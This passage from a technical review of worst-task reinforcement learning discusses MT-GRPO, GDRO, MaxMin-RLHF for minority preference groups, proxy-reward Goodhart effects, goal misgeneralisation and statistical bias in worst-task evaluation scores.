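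The bound also applies to each task's average gap over all rounds, not to the final network's gap. The final network may be poor, as the sprinkler's latest policy was in every round of its game. It may also be much better than the bound, because the average includes the early rounds, before the network had learned anything. The experiments measure the final network's performance, which the theorem doesn't cover.

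The experiments also don't use the theorem's settings. For an error of ε, the theorem sets η to 2·log(k)/ε. The η = 3 used on MT50 therefore corresponds to an error of 2.6, which is larger than the maximum normalised gap of 1. For an error of 0.1 with ten tasks, the theorem would require η = 46 and, even if C were zero, at least 7,500 rounds of training. On MT10, DRATS exceeded the final returns of uniform sampling on the three hard tasks after about 60 rounds.

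### Language models and collapsing weights

Language-model training has a similar imbalance. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it must work out from clues which property each person has. In the ARC tasks, it is given three examples of a rule that transforms a string and must apply the rule to a new string.

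They first tried the strict worst-task objective. In their version, each task's weight z_k is a softmax of an adjustable number ξ_k, and each step changes that number by

−β · z_k · (J_k − J̄),

where J_k is the average reward on task k, J̄ is the weighted average over tasks and β is a step size. The weight of a task below the average rises. In practice, almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps.

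The factor z_k helps explain why the weights took so long to shift. Suppose three tasks have weights of 98%, 1% and 1% and rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The second task is now the worst, but its 1% weight makes its update 33 times smaller than with equal weights. By the time its weight recovers, the network may have become much worse at it, and the weights then shift too far toward it. DRATS's update doesn't include this factor, so a task with a small weight can regain weight faster.

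Ramesh and colleagues' method, MT-GRPO, steadies the weights by also tracking how fast each task is improving. In the update, it replaces J_k with

s_k = I_k + λ·J_k,

where I_k is the change in the GRPO training objective on task k after the latest update. Tasks with a low s_k gain weight. Suppose one task has a reward of 0.3 and has just improved by 0.10, while another has a reward of 0.5 and has improved by 0.01. With λ = 0.2, their scores are 0.16 and 0.11, so the stalled task gains weight although it has the higher reward. With λ = 1.2, the scores are 0.46 and 0.61, and the task with the lower reward gains weight. A large λ therefore brings training closer to the strict worst-task objective.

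### Prompts with no gradient

Even well-chosen weights may not determine what the network learns from. A prompt has no effect on a GRPO update if all its answers get the same reward. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that G independent answers are all right or all wrong is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each answer to a prompt is correct with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers are all correct or all wrong is 0.8% at p = 0.5, but 66% at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Very hard and very easy tasks therefore lose most of their prompts.

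Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the prompts from the first and 20% from the second have no gradient. If a batch contains 50 prompts from each, 10 from the first and 40 from the second remain, so the first task supplies a fifth of the useful data instead of half. The same problem affected ARC with adaptive weights alone. Its weight averaged about 80%, but it supplied only about 45% of the prompts that affected the update.

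MT-GRPO's ratio-preserving sampler sets each task's target number of useful prompts in proportion to its weight. It discards prompts whose answers all got the same reward and draws replacements until it meets the targets or exhausts a fixed budget. To save time, it initially draws more prompts from tasks that tend to lose many. In the example, it would draw 80 prompts from the first task and 20 from the second, leaving 16 useful prompts from each.

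### Results on three and nine tasks

Ramesh and colleagues tested the adaptive weights and the sampler separately on medium-difficulty versions of the three tasks. They also compared them with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards and replaces prompts with no gradient but doesn't control the proportions of the tasks:

| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
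| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler and equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

Adaptive weights alone improved accuracy on the worst task but lowered average accuracy on the other two from 62.9% to 44.9%. Together, those two tasks lost about three points for each point gained on the worst task. The sampler with equal weights improved both the worst task's accuracy and the average on the other two.

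The full MT-GRPO method, with λ = 0.25, reached 58.8% on the worst task, 28.5 points above GRPO. The sampler with equal weights accounts for 24.3 of those points, although it doesn't target the worst task. Part of its advantage comes from extra computation, since it generates more answers per update than GRPO. DAPO also generates extra answers, so it is a fairer comparison. MT-GRPO beat DAPO by 6.2 points, of which 2.0 came from the sampler with equal weights and 4.2 from adapting the weights. With 200 test questions per task, differences this small could partly be noise.

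The improvement can't be divided uniquely between the adaptive weights and the sampler, because the effect of each depends on the other. Adaptive weights add 11.6 points to plain GRPO but only 4.2 when the sampler is already in use. They also work better with the sampler because the network then trains on the mix of tasks they specify. When Ramesh and colleagues kept the rest of MT-GRPO but stopped enforcing that mix, ARC's average weight rose from 43% to 63%, but its share of the useful prompts fell from 43% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%.

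The nine-task experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of the same puzzles. With λ = 1.2, MT-GRPO scored 46.3% on the worst task, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Training on one kind of puzzle after another reached at most 41.1%, partly because the model got worse at earlier puzzles as it trained on later ones.

Raising λ consistently improved the worst task but lowered average accuracy. At high values, most of the gain was on the hard Zebra puzzles. At low values, the model did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Ramesh and colleagues also report the average percentage change in accuracy relative to DAPO, which was highest at λ = 0.1. That measure favours gains on weak tasks, because a rise from 10% to 15% counts as +50% and a fall from 90% to 85% as only −6%.

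The pattern held in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions:

| Method | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.0% |
| DAPO | 25.0% |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.05 | 33.1% |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 37.6% |

MT-GRPO with λ = 0.2 reached 25% on the worst task in about 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours. The higher λ again gave the lower average accuracy. No single value suits every set of tasks, since λ = 0.2 counted as high here but 1.2 gave the best worst-task accuracy on the nine puzzles, so a designer would have to try several values on each new set.

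### Groups defined by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas within mathematics alone in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sort the training prompts into ten bins by the model's recent success rate on each one, where an attempt succeeds if at least one of eight answers is right. Bin 0 holds prompts with a success rate below 10%, and prompts change bins as the model improves.

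Unlike fixed tasks, these bins are defined by success rate, so bin 0 stays below 10% as long as it contains any prompts. Better training moves prompts out of the bin but can't raise its success rate above that level, so the worst bin's success rate is a poor measure of whether training worked.

Panaganti and colleagues propose two methods and test them separately. Prompt-GDRO samples prompts evenly and multiplies each prompt's effect on the update by a weight for its bin. This weight grows exponentially with the bin's recent average training loss. Rollout-GDRO varies the number of answers the model generates per prompt from about 2 to 12, while keeping the overall average at 4.

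The number of answers varies because some bins give noisier gradients than others. If one answer in bin b contributes variance v_b, then n_b answers contribute v_b/n_b. For a fixed average number of answers, the average variance is lowest when n_b is proportional to √v_b. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best split is 2 and 6 answers, which gives an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for 4 answers each. Extra answers also reduce the number of prompts that give no gradient because all their answers get the same reward. At a success probability of 5%, the chance of this falls from 81% with 4 answers to 54% with 12.

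The main results are the chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts (pass@8), measured over all the test benchmarks together:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 9% to 13%, which are 5 to 7 percentage points. Overall performance improved, but these gains aren't evidence that the weakest area improved most. Every model scored lowest on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and those scores rose by only 1 to 3 points. The smallest model's score on MATH 500, an easier benchmark, rose by about 13 points.

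In a small separate study of Prompt-GDRO on MATH problems, the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier style of worst-group training and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The earlier style concentrated training on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24.

Rollout-GDRO did about as well as Prompt-GDRO. It doesn't give harder prompts more weight, as long as training first averages the answers to each prompt, as the paper's formula does. This again suggests that better use of data can produce much of the gain. But Prompt-GDRO also succeeded, and it reweights evenly sampled data, an approach that did worse than uniform training on Gridworld. One possible explanation is that Prompt-GDRO doesn't actually favour the hardest prompts.

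### Is the training loss a measure of difficulty?

Panaganti and colleagues weight their bins by the GRPO loss. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this because the loss doesn't distinguish a mastered task from one the model can't do at all.

The problem also affects prompts whose answers get different rewards. GRPO scores each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. These add up to zero, as they do for any mixture of right and wrong answers. The objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Until the model changes, every ratio is 1, so the average of these products is zero whether the model gets one answer in four right or three in four. The only other term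 in Panaganti and colleagues' loss is a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

After an update, the objective rises above zero if the better answers have become more likely. Ramesh and colleagues use it in I_k because it contains some information about progress, and they measure the level of performance by the reward itself. The progress signal is ambiguous because a mastered task and a hopeless one both stop improving, so λ has to be large enough for the difference in reward to separate them. The reward is only as reliable as the check that produces it. All the tasks in these experiments have answers that a program can check, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how well the method would work without such checks.

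Prompt-GDRO's weights behave as we would expect from this argument. Early in training, they favoured bins with higher success rates than the typical prompt had, whereas a loss that measured failure should have put most of the weight on bin 0. Panaganti and colleagues describe the favoured bins as a learnable frontier, meaning prompts that the model can sometimes solve. Concentrating on these prompts may be a good way to raise overall accuracy, since prompts that the model never solves give GRPO nothing to reinforce, but protecting the worst group is a different goal. A direct test would be to set the weights by each bin's failure rate instead and see whether the gains in pass@8 remain.

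## What if the tasks are different people's preferences or guesses at the true goal?

So far, each reward function r₁, …, r_m has stood for a job. A reward function can also describe how much one group of people likes each of the agent's actions, or one guess at what the designer really wants. The worst-task objective then protects the least satisfied group, or guards against the least favourable guess. It is still a minimum of linear functions of the occupancy measure, so the results on convexity and task weights carry over. Deciding which reward functions to include is harder than extending these results.

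### Groups of people

Developers often fit language models to people's tastes by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. Most reward models assume that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for prompt x with probability

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

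Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single reward model trained on comparisons from several groups learns their average preference. With two groups, this average differs from the preference of a group that supplies a share η of the data by 1 − η times the disagreement between the two groups. For a group that supplies a tenth of the data, the error is nine tenths of the disagreement.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general bound of this kind, and also bounds how far the trained policy falls short of one made for that group alone. They call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't favour any particular compromise, because no single policy can match two tailor-made ones if the groups want opposite things.

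The compromise they propose is the worst-task objective, with one reward r_u for each group u:

maximise, over policies π, the minimum over u of E[r_u(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and the KL term keeps the new model close to it. If we treat a whole answer as one action, the KL term is convex in the answer probabilities, so the problem remains convex. The term also plays the role of Park and colleagues' entropy bonus. For any group weights w there is exactly one best policy,

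π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ w_u·r_u(x,y)/β),

so the right weights determine the policy. *MPO* (2025) makes the same connection in the other direction, and obtains the max-min objective by minimising a weighted-sum objective over the weights.

At each step, Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model on that group's reward alone, instead of gradually adjusting weights across groups. If nobody has labelled the groups, the algorithm first finds them by repeating two steps: it assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then refits each reward model on the people assigned to it. The designer has to choose the number of groups.

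### An experiment with majorities and minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to simulate people with different tastes, in three pairs of groups. For each pair they trained ordinary RLHF models on data with different proportions of the two groups. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's by each group's standards. For the first pair, the results were:

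| Method and data (majority : minority) | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Reward model's accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

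When the majority was twice the size of the minority, the single reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss. RLHF then made the answers worse for the minority than the original model's.

MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate was 12.4 points above the 10:1 model's. The 1:1 model is the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF's own data also seem to have come from equal numbers of both groups. MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate was 5.5 points above the 1:1 model's in this pair, and 0.8 and 2.9 points above it in the other two. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be noise.

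The win rates of both groups rose, which suggests that some answers suited both. Some answers also suited both groups in the paper's smaller experiment, which used GPT-2 and film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, and the rest wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, and MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. A short positive review satisfies everyone, so we can't learn from this experiment what the method does when one group's gain is another's loss.

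### Small groups

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and the two groups scored nearly the same only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, as in the original experiment.

The objective doesn't depend on a group's size, but the method must estimate each group's reward from that group's own comparisons. The bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so a group with a sixteenth as much data has a bound about four times as large. If that group is also the worst off, the language model trains mainly on the least reliable reward estimate.

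Mukherjee and colleagues therefore assume that all the groups value the same few traits in different proportions. Their reward model learns the traits from everyone's data, then estimates only a few weights for each group. This raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. The assumption is reasonable for traits such as clarity, but it may fail for the minority that most needs protection, one that cares about a trait no other group mentions. The model can then learn about that trait only from the minority's own few comparisons.

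### Extreme groups

Suppose 99% of users get a reward of 10 from answer A and 2 from answer B, and the other 1% get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. Without the KL term, the max-min policy always gives answer B. Compared with always giving A, this raises the small group's reward by 0.1 and lowers everyone else's by 8.

One reply is that these numbers may not be comparable. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. But it can change the max-min policy, as the constant bonus did for the sprinkler, and comparing answers can't reveal the constant. The scale of the rewards is also a problem, because it reflects how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much they care. A reward difference of 1 means that a group chooses the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a difference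 of 2.9 means 95%.

A designer therefore has to normalise each group's rewards, for example so that its worst answer scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the 99-to-1 example, the policy then chooses A or B with equal probability. This is less extreme, but 1% of the users still determine half of the answers. If that seems wrong, the problem is that the objective ignores group size, which no choice of units can fix. The designer could instead maximise the average reward of the worst-off tenth of *people*. The small group then makes up only a tenth of the score, and the policy chooses A.

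Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, concede that the max-min objective may be too conservative. They offer a parameter that moves it towards the average, but leave open how to set it. Their method skips the reward model and trains directly on each group's comparisons, giving more weight to groups with high accumulated losses. (They abbreviate it as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the algorithm of that name.)

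They tested it with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than the ordinary version, and smaller differences between groups. Two groups did worst at the start. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. So a group can do badly for reasons other than a lack of data.

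In this method, the prompt names the group, so the model can give each country a different answer. The countries compete only for training and the network's capacity, so the experiment is closer to the robot-arm benchmarks than to a dispute over a shared policy.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) studies the harder case, where one model has to serve all groups. It keeps a running score for each group and turns the scores into softmax weights, much as Corrado and colleagues do with return gaps. Groups with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average. On two sets of opinion surveys and three small models, it improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and in most settings it had a higher average score than using the strict minimum. A frozen model supplied the groups' preferences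 by predicting their survey answers, so the scores measure agreement with those predictions.

The choice of groups affects who is protected. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any claim to respect diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. In the five-country experiment, each country's most popular answer counts as the preferred one, so people who disagree with most of their compatriots have no protection, however well their country scores.

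Some other robust training methods don't address disagreement. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect a model against changes in the mix of prompts. Their adversary can put more weight on difficult comparisons or prompts, within a set distance of the training data, but there is only one reward model. They mention earlier work that is robust over a class of reward models, but object that it is unclear how to choose the class.

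### A designer who is unsure of the reward

The same question arises when there is only one person to please but the agent doesn't know exactly what that person wants. One early answer was to use an expert's behaviour as a baseline. As Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, apprenticeship learning asks for a policy that does as well as the expert under any reward in a given set:

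maximise, over λ, the minimum over r of ⟨λ, r⟩ − ⟨λ_expert, r⟩.

Syed and Schapire treated this as a zero-sum game in 2007, scoring the agent by its return minus the expert's. Copying the expert scores zero under every reward, so the best worst-case score is never negative. Subtracting the expert's return also cancels any constant added to the reward. The comparison between groups omits this subtraction.

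In 2017, work on inverse reward design treated the reward a designer had written down as evidence about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also call the written reward a proxy, and study what happens as an agent optimises it harder. Goodhart's law predicts that the true return will rise at first and then fall. They tested this in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

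They explain it with the polytope of occupancy measures. At first, training moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the true reward is less than 90° away from the proxy, both returns rise. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

Angles between rewards make sense here because a reward is a list of numbers, and so a vector. Karwowski and colleagues first remove the part of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies. Two rewards then have an angle of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Suppose the designer believes that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. The candidates are all rewards within that angle, scaled to the same length. If that length is 1, a policy's lowest return over the candidates is

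a·cos θ − b·sin θ,

where a is its proxy return and b is the length of the part of its occupancy measure at right angles to the proxy. Dividing by cos θ gives their training objective, a − b·tan θ: the proxy return minus a penalty for sideways movement. Although the set of candidates is infinite, every local maximum over occupancy measures is still a global one.

Three invented policies show how the choice depends on θ:

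| Policy | a | b | Lowest return, θ = 10° | Lowest return, θ = 30° | Lowest return, θ = 85° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 10 | 6 | 8.8 | 5.7 | −5.1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 1 | 7.7 | 6.4 | −0.3 |
| Nearly idle | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

A designer who is confident in the proxy chooses the ambitious policy, and one who trusts it less chooses the moderate one. At 85°, almost any reward is possible, and the best policy does almost nothing. If the designer assumes 10° but the true reward is 85° from the proxy, the ambitious policy can return −5.1, far below the 8.8 calculated for 10°.

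### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues didn't test that objective. Their experiments used a simpler method, which trains on the proxy and stops when its return rises by less than sin θ times the length of the reward per unit of movement in the occupancy measure. At that point the direction of travel is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy, so it is more than 90° away from some candidate, whose return has started to fall. With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy return rises at less than half of its fastest possible rate. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

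Early stopping prevented the fall in true return in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as the return would fall under a single candidate reward, even if it would still rise under nearly all the others. It gave up less when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers generated both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them, but a real designer would have to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as ordinary training on the proxy.

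### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. In training, "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". If the cheese later moves, the mouse may run skilfully to an empty corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an adversary that chooses the mazes while the reward stays the same.

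Their first theorem explains why the average objective is vulnerable. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce that mouse. Now suppose mazes that distinguish the goals make up a share β of those the mouse meets later, and going to the corner can reduce its return by more than C in each. The mouse may then lose more than βC on average. With α = 1%, β = 100% and C = 0.5, a mouse within 1% of perfect in training could later lose more than half of the possible return.

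The second theorem concerns regret, the best achievable return minus the return achieved. A mouse that sees the whole maze could in principle solve every maze perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If a mouse's worst-case regret is within ε of zero, its regret is at most ε in every maze, and therefore under any mix of mazes. If the mouse can't see the whole maze, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

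The experiments used two cheese mazes and a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training drew mazes from a fixed mix. The regret-based methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them more often. One of these methods, ACCEL, also made edited copies of stored mazes.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training learned the right goal only if about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of unusual mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. ACCEL estimated the best possible return from the best run so far, and the mouse rarely did well by chance in the unusual mazes, so ACCEL underestimated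 their regret.

The adversary also needs a way to find the unusual mazes. When none existed in the training mix, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. An adversary that minimised return instead of maximising regret did much worse. About 80% of its stored mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes, and the mouse learned little even about the ordinary ones.

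Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes. If the designer had rewarded the corner by mistake, going there would cause no regret, so the adversary would find nothing to correct. Their method and that of Karwowski and colleagues therefore protect against different errors.

### Too few candidates, or too many

The worst-case guarantee also holds if the true reward is a weighted average of the listed rewards, because the agent's true return is then the same weighted average of its returns on them, which is at least as high as the lowest. A designer who can't decide how to balance a delivery robot's speed against its battery life can therefore list both, and the guarantee covers every balance between them. It doesn't cover anything that all the listed rewards leave out. If the neighbours want quiet at night, training for the worst case over speed and battery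 life won't reward the robot for being quiet.

Adding more candidates can lower the guaranteed return but never raise it. In the extreme case, the list contains a reward and its exact opposite, so at least one of the two returns is always zero or negative and no policy can guarantee more than zero. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues consider rewards of the form w·φ, where φ is a list of features of the agent's situation and w is any list of weights with length at most 1. For a single policy, the lowest return is minus the length of its average feature vector, so the best policy makes that vector as short as possible. If the features record which kind of place the agent is in, this policy spreads its time evenly over all of them, which is safe in a formal sense but not useful to anyone.

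### Several policies instead of one

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues avoid this by training a set of policies and letting the agent see the reward before it picks a policy. Their algorithm finds the reward on which the current set does worst, trains a policy for that reward, adds it to the set, and repeats until no new policy helps. They prove that the worst-case return rises with every addition.

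Knowing the reward in advance may not improve the worst case. Suppose the sprinkler knows its reward before it acts, and the reward can be any weighted average of the two fields' tasks. By the minimax equality, it still can't guarantee more than the 4/3 that the single worst-task policy guarantees without knowing the reward.

The same thing happens in the paper's grid world, where each square holds one of four kinds of item or nothing. A reward that penalises all five features equally gives every policy a return of −1/√5, or about −0.45, so no set of policies can guarantee more. A single policy that split its time equally among the five features would guarantee the same return.

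Having several policies helps when the rewards are less adversarial. The researchers drew 500 random rewards and let the agent choose the best policy in its set for each. Their algorithm needed four policies to reach an average return of 0.1, while two simpler ways of building the set needed seven and nine. This only helps if someone tells the agent the reward before it acts. A company could do something similar by training one language model for each group and asking users which they prefer, but a designer who never learns the true reward still has to choose a single policy.

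## What does a good worst-task score prove?

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% on each of ten tasks. If an engineer runs 50 test episodes per task and reports the lowest of the ten measured success rates, the reported rate will be 71% on average.

Each of the ten measured rates is right on average, but the lowest comes from whichever task had the worst luck. Let X be the number of successes in 50 episodes on one task. The lowest of the ten counts is at least x only if all ten are, so

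P(lowest count ≥ x) = P(X ≥ x)¹⁰.

Adding these probabilities for x = 1 to 50 gives the expected lowest count, 35.5 out of 50, or 71%. A single task has a 6% chance of scoring 70% or less, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 47%.

If an agent is equally good at ten tasks, its expected minimum score is roughly its true success rate minus 1.54 standard errors. Here one standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. With 500 episodes per task, the expected minimum rises to about 77%, and with 50 tasks and 50 episodes each, it falls to 67%. The three-puzzle language-model experiment used 200 questions per task, so a model with a true accuracy of 60% on every task would have an expected minimum of about 57%.

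van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the mirror image of this result. The highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average, unless the truly best options come out on top every time. Reversing the signs gives the result for the lowest. The bias is therefore small when one task is clearly the worst and large when many tasks are close to it. This is awkward for worst-task training, which tends to even out the returns:

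| Agent | True success rates | True worst | Expected measured worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten tasks | 80% | 71% |
| B | 95% on nine tasks, 72% on one | 72% | 72% |

With 50 episodes per task, agent B has the better expected score, although agent A is better on its worst task.

The measured gap between the best and worst tasks has a similar bias. Agent A's best and worst tasks will appear to be 17 points apart on average, even though all ten tasks are equal. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study this problem for models that serve many groups of people. In a standard income dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after correcting for sampling noise. They also warn against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. Resampling adds more noise to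 a measure that noise has already inflated, so the resulting intervals can miss the true value far too often.

No estimator of the maximum or minimum is unbiased in general. The lowest observed task score is, on average, below the true worst-task score. An alternative is to use half of the episodes to pick the task that looks worst and the other half to score it. This score is right on average if the tasks are equally good, but too high on average if they differ and the engineer sometimes picks the wrong one.

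A confidence bound is more useful for a safety claim. If the lowest-scoring task has 36 successes in 50 episodes, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% lower bound of 60% on its true success rate. When every task has 50 episodes, this is the lowest of the ten tasks' bounds, and it is also a valid 95% lower bound on the true worst rate. It needs no correction for testing ten tasks, because the bound for the truly worst task exceeds that task's true rate at most 5% of the time, and the lowest of the ten bounds can't be higher than this one.

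Claims about all ten tasks at once, such as which tasks pass, need simultaneous bounds. The simplest method allows each task a 0.5% chance of error, so the chance of any error is at most 5%. The bound for 36 successes then falls to 53%.

### Picking the best checkpoint

During training, engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Suppose someone tests 20 checkpoints, all as good as agent A, and reports the highest of their 20 worst-task scores. The expected result is 77%, compared with 71% for any one of them. The upward bias from picking the best checkpoint partly cancels the downward bias from taking the minimum, but this cancellation is unreliable. With a single task, only the upward bias remains, and the best of the 20 scores would average 90%.

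The larger problem is that comparisons with other methods become unfair. A method that tests only its final checkpoint would average 71% and look six points worse, even if its agent were identical. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes fixes this. Its expected score is then 71%, which is still too low, but by the same amount for both methods. A confidence bound computed from the new episodes needs no correction for the number of checkpoints, whereas one computed from the original episodes would have to account for all 20.

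The effect also appears in language-model training. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares scores at each method's best checkpoint with scores after a fixed amount of training. Picking the best checkpoint added 1.98 points on average for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. The main results held under both measures, but several methods separated by less than a point changed order.

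*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer terminal, picks every method's checkpoint by success on validation tasks and keeps the benchmark tasks for the final report. This procedure is sound. The paper also repeats the benchmark evaluation three times, but the spread of those results reflects only chance variation in testing one trained network. Training again from scratch could produce a very different network.

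Reporting the final checkpoint avoids the selection bias, and many programs do this by default. However, *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the final policy is not guaranteed to be the best one found. Selecting a checkpoint with a small validation set does not guarantee an improvement either. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies training on worked examples, left it unclear whether the selected checkpoints were better than the final ones.

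*For SALE* (2023) selects checkpoints by their lowest score in a few assessment episodes, separate from the test episodes. This favours consistent policies and saves time, because assessment can stop as soon as one episode scores below the saved checkpoint's minimum. But this method protects against bad runs on one task, which is different from protecting the worst of several tasks.

### One deployment or many

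Even if the engineer knew every success rate exactly, the worst-task score would still be an average over many runs, so it wouldn't show whether tasks tend to fail together. Suppose a robot does ten jobs a day and succeeds at each with probability 95%, which makes its worst-task score 95%. If its failures are independent, it completes all ten jobs on 60% of days and almost never fails all ten. If every failure comes from the same faulty camera, it completes all ten on 95% of days and fails all ten on the other 5%.

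How many runs someone cares about can also change which policy is best. Suppose the sprinkler draws one field at random for each run, choosing north a third of the time, and we take the lower of the two fields' average returns over n runs:

| Number of runs | Expected lower average, one random field per run | Expected lower average, always splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1 |
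| 100 | 1.22 | 1 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 1 |

The first row is the expected minimum, and the last is the minimum of the expected returns. Someone with only ten growing seasons would still do slightly better by splitting the water.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, study this mismatch for objectives that depend on how an agent spends its time. Let d_n be the shares of time spent in each state over n runs, and let F be a concave function, such as the lowest of several returns. Then

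E[F(d_n)] ≤ F(E[d_n]).

Most methods maximise the right-hand side, but someone who deploys the agent for n runs can expect the left-hand side. The two sides are equal for a single ordinary reward. For the lowest of several returns, they are equal only if the same task is the worst, or tied for the worst, in every set of n runs.

They also bound how much an agent can lose over n runs by using the policy that is best in the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

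4LT · √(2S · log(4T/δ)/n),

where S is the number of states, T is the number of steps per run, and L limits how sharply F can change. The loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but the formula is a poor guide to how many runs are enough. With ten states, ten steps, L = 1 and δ = 5%, it takes 21 million runs to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

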